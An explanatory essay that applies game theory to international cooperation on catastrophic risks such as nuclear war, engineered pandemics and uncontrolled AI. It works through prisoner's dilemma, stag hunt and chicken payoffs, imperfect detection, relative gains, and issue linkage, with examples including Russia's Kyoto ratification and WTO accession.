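# Linked issues and multilevel games in international cooperation on global catastrophic risks

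## What game do states play over a shared catastrophic risk?

Global catastrophic risks are risks of serious harm to people across most of the world, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. No state can shut out these dangers alone, so states try to contain them together through treaties, inspections and informal bargains. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) uses a stricter test, a plausible loss of 10% or more of the world's population, and reserves "existential risk" for human extinction or a drastic and permanent curtailment of progress. It maps the treaties and agencies that deal with such dangers and finds the coverage fragmented. International law covers nuclear weapons and climate change, for instance, but mostly without clear means of enforcement, and it has largely failed to solve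 the underlying collective action problem.

Every state gains if all hold back from a dangerous activity, and each may gain a little more if the others hold back while it does not. A government can fine or imprison people who break a common rule, but no such authority stands above states. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, which does not imply chaos. Whether restraint can survive under anarchy depends on states' incentives, which can be written down using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Governments also trade with one another and answer to voters, ministries and firms at home, and these ties can change what restraint is worth to them. The simplest case leaves these ties out and has two states and a single issue.

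### Three games from one set of numbers

Suppose each of two states can hold back a dangerous weapons programme or race ahead with it. If both hold back, each receives 3, the reward for mutual cooperation (R). If both race, each receives 1 (P, for punishment). If only one races, it receives 5 (T, for temptation) and the other receives 0 (S, for sucker). Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, because it receives 5 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other races. So in this game, called the prisoner's dilemma, both states race and receive 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

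Officials reasoned this way long before the theory existed. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson reasoned that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, and would be much worse off if only Russia built one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and both would have spent the money. He concluded in favour of building, but the memorandum does not mention the fourth possibility, that neither side builds.

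These payoffs leave out the catastrophe. Including it means subtracting the expected loss, which is the probability of the disaster times the damage. A 3% chance of damage worth 100, for example, is an expected loss of 3. The result depends on how the expected loss varies with the number of racers.

| Payoff to a state that… | Prisoner's dilemma: no catastrophe | Stag hunt: both pay 3 if anyone races | Chicken: both pay 1 with one racer, 4 with two |
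|---|---|---|---|
| races while the other holds back (T) | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| holds back, as the other does (R) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| races, as the other does (P) | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| holds back while the other races (S) | 0 | −3 | −1 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. If all the hunters keep their posts, they catch a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. In a stag hunt between two states, each does best to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. In chicken, each state wants to race while the other holds back, but if both race, both get their worst result.

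Two thresholds separate the games. Racing alone leaves a state worse off than holding back if a lone racer causes a loss above T − R, which is 2 here. Joining a race leaves it worse off if the second racer adds a loss above P − S, which is 1. In the stag hunt, a lone racer already causes the full loss of 3, so no state wants to start a race, but a second racer adds nothing, so no state wants to be the only one holding back. In chicken, only the second threshold is passed, so each state wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. If one racer causes a loss of 3 and two cause a loss of 5, both thresholds are passed, so restraint is best whatever the other state does and there is no dilemma.

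A larger disaster does not by itself rule out mutual racing. If the whole cost falls as soon as either state races, mutual racing is an equilibrium whether the cost is 3 or 3,000, meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone. But a larger cost does reduce how confident each state must be that the other will hold back. For a shared cost c above 2, a state does at least as well by holding back if it thinks the probability that the other will hold back is at least 1/(c − 1). That threshold is one half when c is 3 and one tenth when c is 11. Both governments also have to believe the cost is that high. A state that puts the cost at 1 still sees a prisoner's dilemma and races, and a neighbour that expects this does better to race too.

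Jervis gives several reasons why a hunter might doubt the others even though all of them prefer the stag. Another hunter might misunderstand the situation, lose self-control at the sight of a rabbit, or distrust a third hunter. States have further reasons for doubt because leaders cannot bind their successors, and because many steps that make one state safer make others less safe, which political scientists call the security dilemma. For example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also threaten other states' trade and colonies.

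In Chicken, by contrast, a state that expects the other to race should yield, so each tries to convince the other that it will race. If neither succeeds, each state races with probability one third in the only symmetric equilibrium, and both race one time in nine. Jervis adds that large benefits from cooperation can produce the same contest as large losses from conflict, because whoever can credibly threaten to walk away can demand a better share. His example is French president Charles de Gaulle, who won concessions by threatening to break up the Common Market.

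### Repetition, and what weakens it

States usually meet again, and that can rescue restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, and after that races for good. Holding back forever is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which sums to R/(1 − δ). Racing now brings T once and P in every later period, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

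R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A state with a δ of 0.8 gets 15 from holding back and 9 from racing, so it holds back. A state with a δ of 0.3 gets 4.3 from holding back and 5.4 from racing, so it races.

The calculation assumes that the other side sees a breach at once. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proved an exact condition for breaches that others may miss, and verified the proof by computer. If ψ is the chance that others detect a breach, the threat of a permanent return to racing sustains restraint only when

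(1 − δ)(T − R) ≤ δψ(R − P).

With the same payoffs, this becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + ψ). The threshold is still 0.5 if detection is certain, but it rises to 0.67 if the chance of detection is one in two and to 0.91 if it is one in ten. Dasdan also showed that no other arrangement based on public signals does better at sustaining full cooperation, provided the other states cannot push a cheat's payoff below that from mutual racing. The model leaves out false alarms and punishment from outside the game. Dasdan did not measure δ or ψ for any real danger, so the condition shows that poorer detection makes cooperation harder to sustain, but it cannot be used to predict whether a given treaty will hold.

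Biological weapons are a clear example of a risk where violations are hard to detect. Rhodes and Kemp report that the treaty banning them has no verification regime, after negotiations for one failed in the early 2000s, and that its support unit had three staff. The organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban carried out inspections and had around 500 staff and an annual budget of about €70 million. Since the same laboratories and equipment serve medicine and weapons, an outsider can learn little about a biological programme without inspecting its facilities.

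Slow responses also make cooperation harder to sustain. If a state that cheats receives T for L periods before anyone responds, the condition for cooperation becomes δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). If the minimum δ is 0.5 with a lag of one period, it rises to 0.79 with a lag of three and 0.93 with a lag of ten.

Some breaches cannot be answered effectively even when everyone sees them. In a breakout, the cheating state gains such a large lead before others can respond that a return to racing no longer reduces its payoff to 1. If it gets 2 in every later period, the threshold discount factor is 2/3. If it gets 3 or more, at least as much as from mutual restraint, no discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain restraint. Leads of this kind are central to formal models of AI races.

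The prospect of catastrophe also weakens the threat of punishment. The usual punishment for racing is more racing, which brings on the disaster. Because mutual racing is so bad in the chicken column, the formula would give a threshold of only 1/7. But a state facing a racer receives −1 by yielding and −3 by racing back, so its rival will find a threat of permanent retaliation hard to believe.

The number of states also affects whether each one races. Suppose racing brings a state a private gain of 2 and does harm of 12 that falls evenly on everyone. Among four states, a racer bears 3 of its own harm and does better to hold back. Among a hundred, it bears only 0.12 and does better to race, even though each state ends up 10 worse off if all of them race than if all hold back. In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, the economist Scott Barrett studied how many players in a linear prisoner's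 dilemma could sustain full cooperation through a treaty that enforces itself. He found that only a "small" number could, but what counts as small depends on the problem, so three countries can be too many for one problem and 200 can be few enough for another. Cooperation among all 200 or so states survives only when the gains from it are small. When the gains are large, the loyal members would lose a lot by suspending cooperation to punish a deserter, and everyone knows that they would rather not.

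### Three schools and the argument over relative gains

*International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, an essay by a doctoral student in international relations, compares the field's three main schools of theory, which differ on what makes cooperation difficult. Realists expect little lasting cooperation because states have no authority to protect them and must secure their own survival. States therefore fear cheating and worry about how much a partner gains, since that partner may later become an enemy. Institutionalists start from the same prisoner's dilemma but hope that repetition, monitoring and linking issues can help states cooperate. Constructivists hold that the nature of anarchy depends on ideas and habits, and that states learn their interests.

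The institutionalist case owes most to Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane. Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the winning strategy was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. Axelrod and Keohane then argued that cooperation among states depends on how far their interests conflict, how much they value the future, and how many states are involved. International institutions help by making breaches visible and by giving states a reputation to lose. They also pointed out that games are nested in other games, across issues and between domestic and foreign politics, and called these multilevel games.

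Joseph Grieco, a realist, replied that they had the payoffs wrong. In his account, a state that gets V while its partner gets W acts on V − k(W − V), where k measures how much it minds falling behind. Payoffs stay the same when both states get equal amounts, but the temptation rises from 5 to 5 + 5k and the sucker's payoff falls from 0 to −5k. The threshold for restraint in the repeated game becomes (2 + 5k)/(4 + 5k), which is 0.6 when k is 0.2 and 0.78 when k is 1. In the stag hunt, racing alone beats mutual restraint once k exceeds 0.2, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. A shared catastrophe doesn't narrow the gap between winner and loser, because it lowers both payoffs by the same amount.

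Duncan Snidal accepted this for two states in a prisoner's dilemma, and thought it a good reason to treat anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. In other settings he found the effect much weaker. The stag hunt in the table is fragile because mutual restraint is worth only 1 more than racing alone. If the shared cost rises from 3 to 10, k has to exceed 1.6 before the game changes back. The effect also weakens as more states take part. If A gains 3 and B gains 4 from a deal while C stays out, A falls 1 behind B but moves 3 ahead of C, so even a state that cares about rank has reason to sign.

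Robert Powell questioned where k comes from. In his model, states care only about what they end up with, but a rival that gains more today may be able to use the advantage in a war tomorrow. States therefore behave as though they cared about relative gains when the expected losses from war are small enough to make fighting worthwhile, and otherwise they take the deal. This seems the better account, since it predicts that states will worry about relative gains more over technologies that convert into military power than over vaccines. The political scientist Steven V. Miller recommends Powell's work in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) and finds the original debate badly posed, because dividing any good is relative by nature. For example, when India accepted the status quo in a dispute with China, China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted,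 regardless of any goodwill that followed.

Constructivists would say that k depends on who the partner is. Alexander Wendt distinguished three cultures of anarchy, in which states see each other as enemies (Hobbesian), rivals (Lockean) or friends (Kantian). Friendship can be modeled as a positive weight on the other state's payoff. If a state counts each unit the other receives as two thirds of a unit of its own, mutual restraint is worth 5, the same as racing alone, and above that weight the dilemma disappears. Almost no pair of rival powers comes close to that weight. Norms may do more, by lowering a state's payoff from racing. The essay's example is the taboo on chemical weapons, which led to a treaty and made any later use more damaging to the state that broke it. But Jervis warns against assuming good intentions. In the 1930s Britain treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances,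 and this policy, which was well designed for a Germany that wanted the status quo, helped to destroy Europe.

### Why security is harder than trade

Repeated interaction does not sustain cooperation as well on missiles as on tariffs. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, asked why states have built so many more rules for economic affairs than for security. Anarchy, the lack of a government above states, cannot fully explain the difference, since states cooperate extensively on economic affairs under it. Lipson points instead to the danger of misplaced trust and the difficulty of monitoring the other side. A state that keeps its tariffs low while a partner cheats loses some sales and can retaliate the next year, but a state that disarms while a rival cheats may not survive to retaliate. Cheating on security agreements is also harder to detect. Opponents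 of SALT II, the 1979 treaty on American and Soviet strategic weapons, stressed the limits of surveillance without inspectors on the ground, whereas trade negotiators in the same decade made hidden import barriers more visible to foreign producers.

The threshold (T − R)/(T − P) omits half of this argument because it does not include S, the sucker's payoff, which matters whenever a state is unsure whom it faces. Suppose δ is 0.8 and the other state will either cooperate until someone cheats or race from the start. Compared with racing, offering restraint gains 6 over the long run if the partner is trustworthy and loses P − S in the first period if it is not. With S at 0, the loss is 1, and a state should offer restraint if it thinks the partner is at least 14% likely to be trustworthy. With S at −20, closer to a military defeat, and the other payoffs unchanged, the loss is 21 and the required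 likelihood is 78%.

Lipson observed that as both superpowers grew more afraid of a first strike, strategic cooperation became harder just when they most needed it. But security can also favor cooperation. Jervis described the best situation as one in which cheating does a state little harm but a breakdown of cooperation does it great harm, and he thought mutual nuclear deterrence came close. Lipson thought such situations were more common in economics. By the same reasoning as Jervis's, some American analysts around 1960 wanted the Soviet Union to protect its missiles in hardened silos, since a rival that could survive a surprise attack would have less reason to strike early. States can also split one large bargain into many small ones and check compliance after each, so that a betrayal sets the victim back by only one step.

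Economic ties alone do not make states show restraint. Jervis notes that the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second World War, yet the two fought. To use trade to affect a security bargain, a state has to make it depend on how the other side behaves in that bargain, and governments are poorly organised to do this. Lipson pointed out that separate bureaucracies handle separate international regimes, which makes each regime more stable over time but weakens the links between them.

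Issue linkage means making what happens on one issue depend on what happens on another. In negotiation linkage, states settle two issues in one bargain, so that a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. In enforcement linkage, they punish a breach on one issue through another, for example by raising tariffs on a country that breaks an arms limit. This adds a penalty from outside the repeated game. In participation linkage, they penalise a state on one issue for staying out of an agreement on another. In a two-level game, leaders bargain with foreign governments and domestic groups at the same time.

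## How can trading one issue for another produce a deal?

Suppose country A wants to inspect high-risk laboratories in country B, and B wants A to open its market to B's exports. The inspections are worth +6 to A and −2 to B. The market opening is worth −2 to A and +5 to B. If the two governments negotiate each issue separately, B refuses the inspections and A refuses to open its market. If they negotiate both as a package, A gets 6 − 2 = 4 and B gets 5 − 2 = 3, so both have reason to sign.

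Cash payments could achieve the same result. A could pay B anything between 2 and 6 to accept inspections, and B could pay A between 2 and 5 for access to its market. But states rarely make such payments, according to *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018). *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) argued that linkage can replace cash because each side compensates the other with a concession. This went against the usual view of linkage at the time, when most of the publicised cases involved a country trying to use its dominance of one issue, or its power to veto a deal on it, to win concessions on other issues.

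A concession is harder to adjust than a payment. If inspections are worth −6 to B rather than −2, the package gives A 4 and B −1. B refuses, although the two countries together would gain 3. Adding a third issue worth −1 to A and +3 to B would make the deal acceptable to both, leaving A with 3 and B with 2. But adding an issue can also prevent a deal that both would have accepted. If A insists on adding a demand worth +1 to itself and −4 to B to the original package, B's total falls from 3 to −1. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the list of issues as something negotiators choose, and found that adding or removing an issue can create, widen or destroy the range of deals that both sides would accept. It can also simply shift the gains towards the stronger side.

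Jepsen (2011) found in *Fra konflikt til kompromis* that linking issues in climate negotiations had helped governments agree on technology, deforestation, adaptation and finance, but had done less to help them agree on cutting emissions. Jepsen also warned that deadlock on one issue can hold up all the others in a package.

Adding parties can also make a deal possible. Sebenius gives the example of an owner selling a risky business to a buyer who dislikes risk even more than the owner does. Suppose the business is worth 100 on average. The owner would take 90 to be rid of the risk, but the buyer would pay only 80, so no price suits both. If the buyer shares the business equally with three partners who have the same attitude to risk, the total discount for risk falls from 20 to 5. Together they would pay up to 95, which is enough for a sale. States could share the cost of an uncertain research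 programme in this way, but they could not do the same with a pandemic, because one country's losses do not reduce another's.

### When linking two dilemmas adds something

So far each issue has been a single concession that one side makes to the other, but games over catastrophic risks usually require restraint from both. *The importance of structure in linking games* (Just and Netanyahu, 2000) examines what two players gain by linking two such games. In the table's example, X and Y are both prisoner's dilemmas. Each pair of numbers shows A's payoff and then B's, compared with what they get if neither holds back.

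| Who holds back | Issue X (A, B) | Issue Y (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only A | −4, 3 | −2, 5 |
| Only B | 6, −2 | 3, −4 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the states negotiate the issues separately and both hold back on both, A gets 3 and B gets 2. B would never agree to hold back alone on X, nor A on Y, because each would do better with no deal on that issue. If they link the issues, they can agree that B alone holds back on X and A alone holds back on Y. A then gets 4 and B gets 3, as in the inspections example, so both do better than under full cooperation. Linking makes this possible because only each state's total across the two issues has to beat no deal.

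The example works because B's restraint matters most on X, A's restraint matters most on Y, and the two issues are of similar size. If every payoff on Y were a tenth as large, the exchange would give A 5.8 and B −1.5, and B would refuse it. Linking two identical, symmetric dilemmas does little. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, full cooperation on both issues gives each state 6, while an exchange in which each state holds back alone on one issue gives each 5. Linking therefore adds an option that both states like less than one they could already agree on.

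Across many pairs of prisoner's dilemmas, Just and Netanyahu found that when the two games have broadly similar shapes, the best attainable outcomes with and without linkage overlap around full cooperation. Linkage adds outcomes only further from full cooperation, where the states share the gains very differently. They concluded that linking is never better than separate play when the players would choose full cooperation under linkage. The result concerns which outcomes are possible, not whether the players will keep their promises, which may depend on whether a broken promise on one issue can be punished on another.

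Those outer outcomes matter when full cooperation would divide the gains very unequally. Just and Netanyahu had in mind the Israeli–Palestinian water negotiations, where they expected joint projects to favour Israel because of differences in the two economies and in the location of the water. They predicted the result with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains relative to no deal. Under this rule, linking water to an issue that favours the Palestinians could make the deal more equal with only a small loss in total gains. But they did not estimate the payoffs, so they did not show that a suitable issue exists.

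They also criticised earlier economists for assuming that linking asymmetric dilemmas always adds something. Their finding that linkage often adds only a little is more useful than their claim that in many cases it adds nothing. The latter goes too far, because the outcomes are identical only if six equations among the ten payoffs hold at once, which would be a remarkable coincidence for two real issues.

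The results for other games are less encouraging. Linking two games of chicken adds no new outcomes. In chicken, a state that yields alone is still better off than if both race, so separate negotiations already allow one-sided restraint. Linking two stag hunts adds nothing either, according to Just and Netanyahu, because both players already prefer full cooperation on each issue. But Jervis's hunters also preferred the stag, and doubt about one another stopped them. A package of concessions removes that doubt only if it changes what each side expects the other to do.

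### Who gains from a joint negotiation

Linking two issues can raise the total gains and still leave one side worse off than separate talks would. Suppose A and B are negotiating over a tariff cut and stricter patent rules. The tariff cut creates 10 units of benefit for them to divide, and each unit is worth 2 to A and 1 to B. The patent rules create another 10 units, each worth 1 to A and 2 to B, but A has to spend 12 to enforce the rules.

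In separate talks, the Nash bargaining solution splits the tariff units evenly, which gives A 10 and B 5. A refuses the patent rules because it would lose 12 by accepting them, more than it would gain even from all 10 patent units. Now suppose that the countries must settle both issues or neither. A receives all 10 tariff units and one patent unit, worth 21 together, but loses 12 from the patent rules, so it ends up with 9. B receives nine patent units, worth 18. The total rises from 15 to 27, but A ends up with 1 less than in separate talks because it can no longer turn down the patent rules without also giving up the tariff cut.

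The order of negotiation also matters. Suppose the patent rules do not hurt A, the two sides take turns making offers, and both dislike delay. Each side then gets 20 from joint talks and 15 from separate talks held at the same time. But if the countries settle the tariff cut first and put it into effect before discussing patents, A gets 25 and B only 10. B makes concessions on tariffs because it is impatient to reach the patent talks. By the time those begin, A already has its tariff cut and can wait.

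Conconi describes a similar conflict in a model by the economist Brian Copeland. Countries that export pollution-intensive goods want to secure free trade before they negotiate over global pollution. Free trade commits them to polluting more, so their partners have more to lose if the later talks fail. Countries that import these goods want to negotiate both issues together. Linking issues can also hurt countries outside the deal. In Nuno Limão's model, which Conconi also covers, a large country offers a small one lower tariffs in return for better labour or environmental standards. The large country then has a reason to raise its tariffs on everyone else, because this makes the small country's preferential access more valuable.

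### Exchange, extortion and shared knowledge

The political scientist Ernst Haas thought that the reason for linking two issues affects what kind of cooperation follows. His *Why Collaborate?* (1980) describes three kinds of linkage. In tactical linkage, negotiators join unrelated issues purely for leverage. In fragmented linkage, they join issues to hold a coalition together, although its members are still unsure how the issues affect one another. In substantive linkage, the parties come to agree that the issues are causally connected, so that they cannot sensibly deal with one alone.

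Trading laboratory inspections for market access is tactical linkage. Negotiating inspections together with controls on the sale of synthetic DNA would be substantive linkage, since a weakness in one could undo the other. A tactical package is likely to last only while both sides still want the trade, whereas a substantive one gives them a reason to keep it when prices or governments change. The categories can be hard to apply. Haas relied heavily on Robert Rothstein's study of the 1970s commodity price negotiations, even though Rothstein considered the linkage there essentially tactical, a way for a diverse group of developing countries to stay united.

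Tactical linkage can be an offer or a threat, and Kenneth Oye distinguished the two by what a state would do if the other side gave it nothing. A state engages in exchange when it offers, for compensation, to forgo an action that would serve its own interest. It engages in extortion when it threatens to act against its own interest unless the other side compensates it. Oye added a third category, explanation, in which a state truthfully warns that it will act in its own interest in a way that harms the other side, unless the other side makes it worthwhile not to.

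Suppose that trade between A and B is worth 4 to each. A threatens to end it unless B accepts laboratory inspections, which are worth +6 to A and −2 to B. If B believes the threat, it gives in, because losing 2 is better than losing 4. But if B refuses, A would lose 4 by carrying out the threat and still get no inspections, so B has reason to doubt it. A might follow through anyway to make its threats more believable in later disputes, but that is worth losing 4 only if A expects enough such disputes. If A were instead losing 1 from trade, B should believe A, since A would be better off ending trade anyway.

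The same test applies to a state that demands payment for not racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that expects the other to hold back gains 2 by racing, so its warning is credible and a payment of 2 or more could persuade it to hold back. In the stag hunt, it would lose 1 by racing, so the same demand is extortion. The other state may still pay if it is unsure which game they are playing. Paying also gives others a reason to make similar threats.

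It can be hard to tell whether a real case of linkage is an exchange or extortion. Between 1969 and 1972, President Richard Nixon got Japan to limit its textile exports to the United States by linking the limits to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since the Second World War. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, uses the case to argue that theories of mutual benefit neglect unequal power, since a dominant state can make its ally a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Even in Musgrave's model, though, an ally that accepts does at least as well as under the status quo. The return of Okinawa was an exchange, although on poor terms for Japan, if Nixon would otherwise have kept it, but threatening to keep it was extortion if he already thought returning it was in the American interest. Nixon did not link issues as a general rule, and resisted using American security ties to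 get a similar textile deal from Taiwan.

### Why states usually keep issues apart

Most agreements deal with one issue at a time despite the advantages of packages, partly because bargaining over several issues is harder. Conconi notes that the difficulty rises with the number of issues and parties, which may explain why linkage is more common in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones. *The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen, 2022), a master's dissertation, summarises an argument by Henrik Horn and Petros Mavroidis. If two countries each have two options on an issue, there are four possible combinations. Negotiating two such issues separately therefore involves eight combinations in total, while negotiating them together involves 16. With five issues, the totals are 20 and 1,024. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because negotiators don't consider every combination.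 But a package also requires specialists in arms, trade and health to understand one another's subjects.

Another reason is that a good agreement packaged with a bad one survives or ends with it. Vaaßen builds on a model by Ngo Van Long and colleagues in which governments sign before they know how well an agreement will turn out, and can leave a package only by leaving all of it. Suppose that each of two agreements is equally likely to turn out to be worth +4 or −2 to each state, independently of the other agreement, and ends if either state leaves.

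- With separate agreements, each one survives only if it turns out well for both states, which happens a quarter of the time. The two agreements are worth 2 to each state on average.
- With a package, a state stays if at least one of the two agreements turns out well for it, because 4 − 2 is still a gain. The package is worth 2.25 to each state on average.

Linkage helps slightly here because it keeps a partner from leaving over one bad result. If a bad result is worth −3 instead, the package is worth only 1.875 and separate agreements are better. Vaaßen's contribution was to let the same shock hit both countries, which made linkage less attractive. In the example with a bad result of −2, if both countries always get the same result on each agreement, separate agreements are worth 4 and the package 3. Neither country then needs the package to keep its partner from leaving, because both want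 to leave the same agreements. A pandemic or a financial crisis could be such a shock.

### Russia, Kyoto and the World Trade Organization

Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol may be a case in which trade concessions secured action on a global risk. The protocol, adopted in 1997, limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries between 2008 and 2012. To enter into force, it needed ratification by at least 55 states, including industrialised states that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had produced 36% of those emissions, rejected the protocol in 2001. By early 2004, the industrialised states that had ratified it accounted for about 44%. Russia accounted for 17%, so without the United States the protocol could not take effect unless Russia ratified it.

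The European Union (EU) badly wanted the Kyoto Protocol to enter into force. Russia wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and needed to agree terms with the EU, its largest trading partner. In May 2004 they reached a deal in which Russia promised to raise gas prices for its industry, though by less than the EU had originally wanted. President Vladimir Putin said the same day that the EU had met Russia halfway on the WTO, that this was bound to improve Russia's attitude to Kyoto, and that Russia would move faster towards ratifying it. The Russian parliament approved the protocol that October, and it entered into force in February 2005.

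Putin's statement and the timing are good evidence that the two issues were connected, but not that the trade deal was necessary for ratification. Russia's target was to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and the collapse of Soviet industry had already taken them far below it. Ratification required no cuts, so Russia could hope to sell its unused emission allowances, although the American withdrawal had removed the largest likely buyer. The Russian prime minister had said in 2002 that ratification would come soon, but Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, campaigned against it. If the government thought ratifying would leave Russia worse off, it made a real exchange, accepting that loss in return for the EU's concession. If it expected to gain from ratifying anyway, it was threatening to withhold something it wanted, and the EU might have got the same result by waiting, without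 conceding anything. The public record is consistent with either account, and a divided government may not have settled on a view before the EU made its offer.

Ratification gave the protocol legal force and its international emissions trading system a secure basis. It did not bring the United States in or require Russia to cut its emissions, and Russia refused to take on a new target for the period after 2012. The EU could not deliver WTO membership by itself, since Russia still had to satisfy other members. Russia joined the WTO in August 2012, almost eight years after ratifying the protocol.

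## How can a threat on one issue protect cooperation on another?

A package of concessions can persuade two governments to sign an agreement, but each may still gain by accepting the other's concession and breaking its own promise. Enforcement linkage reduces that gain, because a state that cheats on one issue also loses something on another. Trade law allows a limited version of this. For example, the WTO gave Ecuador permission to suspend its intellectual property obligations to the EU in retaliation for the EU's trade policy on bananas, as Limão (2002) notes in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*.

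Suppose two states face two repeated prisoner's dilemmas. On trade, the payoffs are T = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. On restraint over a dangerous technology, they are T = 7, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0. If a breach on either issue ends cooperation only on that issue, cooperation on each issue requires a discount factor δ of at least (T − R)/(T − P).

| | One-time gain from cheating (T − R) | Loss in each later period (R − P) | Minimum δ |
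|---|---|---|---|
| Trade alone | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Technology alone | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both, if any breach ends both | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

The last row is the sum of the first two. If a state expects to lose cooperation on both issues for cheating on either, it might as well cheat on both, so the agreement has to deter cheating on both at once.

At a δ of 0.6, losing 1 in every later period is equivalent to losing 1.5 today. A state that cheats on trade therefore gains 1 and loses 4.5, while one that cheats on technology gains 3 and loses 1.5. If the issues are separate, the states trade freely but race on the technology. If they are linked, a state that cheats on both gains 4 and loses 6, so the states cooperate on both. The threat of losing trade is 3.5 larger than needed to protect trade. Economists call this surplus slack enforcement power, and by linking the issues, the states can use it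 to protect restraint on the technology.

Each state has to pass the test on its own payoffs. Suppose B depends less on trade than A does, and gets 3 rather than 1 when trade cooperation ends. B then loses only 2 per period if cooperation collapses on both issues, so its minimum δ is 0.67. If δ is 0.6, B cheats, even though A would have cooperated.

The state that imposes the punishment also loses 3 in every period. Once A has closed its market, B does best to close its own, so the threat is an equilibrium. But both would gain by agreeing to forget the breach and resume trade, and a state that expects such an agreement has less reason not to cheat. Limão accepts that this reduces the cooperation states can sustain, but thinks it does so with or without linkage and leaves the comparison between the two unchanged. That may be too optimistic, because the pressure to restore trade is stronger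 when the suspended trade is more valuable. Threats of this kind also fail if the breach leaves the victim unable to punish.

### When the same link fails

At a δ of 0.4, losing 1 in every later period is equivalent to losing only 0.67 today. Cooperation on trade alone is still stable, since a state that cheats gains 1 today and loses future payoffs worth 2. But cheating on both issues gains 4 and loses only 2.67, so under a strict link cooperation fails on both. Each state then gets 4 per period, when it could have had 7 by trading freely and racing on the technology.

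States that knew δ was 0.4 would not agree to such a link. But they might overestimate δ, or it might fall after they sign, for instance when a leader who expects to lose office stops caring about later periods. States could also link trade to a more modest promise that covers only a share x of the technology. If the gains and losses shrink in proportion, a state that breaches on both issues gains 1 + 3x and loses 0.67 × (3 + x). The deal holds for any x up to 3/7, or about 43% of the technology.

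Linking two identical issues does not help. The minimum δ for two copies of the trade problem is 2/8, still 0.25, and for two copies of the technology problem it is 6/8, still 0.75. Linkage doubles the punishment but also doubles what a state can gain by cheating on everything at once. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out this logic for firms that compete in several markets, where cooperation means colluding to keep prices high. They called the finding for identical markets an "irrelevance result".

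The issues can differ in timing rather than in payoffs. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives an example with two firms. They can collude in one market if the discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5. In the other, the future counts for δ² rather than δ, as it would if each round took twice as long, so δ must be at least 0.71. If the firms link the markets, 0.62 is enough for both. States could similarly use a quick response on trade to support an arms agreement whose inspections take years.

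Linking issues can also help when the states are tempted to defect on different issues. Suppose that on each of two issues, one state has the payoffs from the trade row and the other has those from the technology row. If A is the tempted state on one issue and B on the other, cooperation on either issue alone needs a δ of 0.75, because either state can end it by defecting. If the issues are linked, a δ of 0.5 is enough to sustain cooperation on both.

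### Moving enforcement and creating it

In these examples, a government adds up its payoffs from the two issues. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, calls such issues separable and finds that linking them can only move spare enforcement power from one to the other. The result changes when the outcome on one issue affects how much a government cares about the other.

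In a dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cheating gains 2 at first and loses 2 in each later period, so cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.5. Two such issues are substitutes if a second gain is worth less than the first and a second loss hurts more. For example, a government might cope with losing either its export markets or its military security, but not both. If cheating on both issues gains 3 instead of 4, and the later loss is 5 per period instead of 4, linking the issues lowers the minimum δ to 3/8, or 0.375. States with a δ of 0.45 would then cooperate on both issues if they were linked, but on neither if they were separate. Spagnolo's companion paper on firms, *On Interdependent Supergames*, contains the same result for collusion.

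When two issues are complements, cheating on one makes cheating on the other more valuable. A state secretly developing a biological weapon, for example, has more to gain from evading limits on laboratory equipment. In an earlier version, *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, Spagnolo concluded that linkage weakens enforcement in this case. The 2001 revision qualified that conclusion, because a state can cheat on both issues at once whether or not an agreement links them. If a double breach gains 5 while the losses still add up to 4, the minimum δ is 5/9, or 0.56, with or without linkage.

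Linkage does harm here only if it prevents governments from handing the issues to separate agencies. An independent agency can cheat only on its own issue, which brings the minimum δ back to 0.5. If governments can keep the agencies separate and still punish any breach on both issues, the minimum falls to 0.33, because a single breach gains 2 and loses 4. The divided bureaucracies that Lipson saw as an obstacle to linkage could therefore make cheating less attractive. Spagnolo's example of such an agency is an independent central bank. Few governments would give a weapons programme that much independence.

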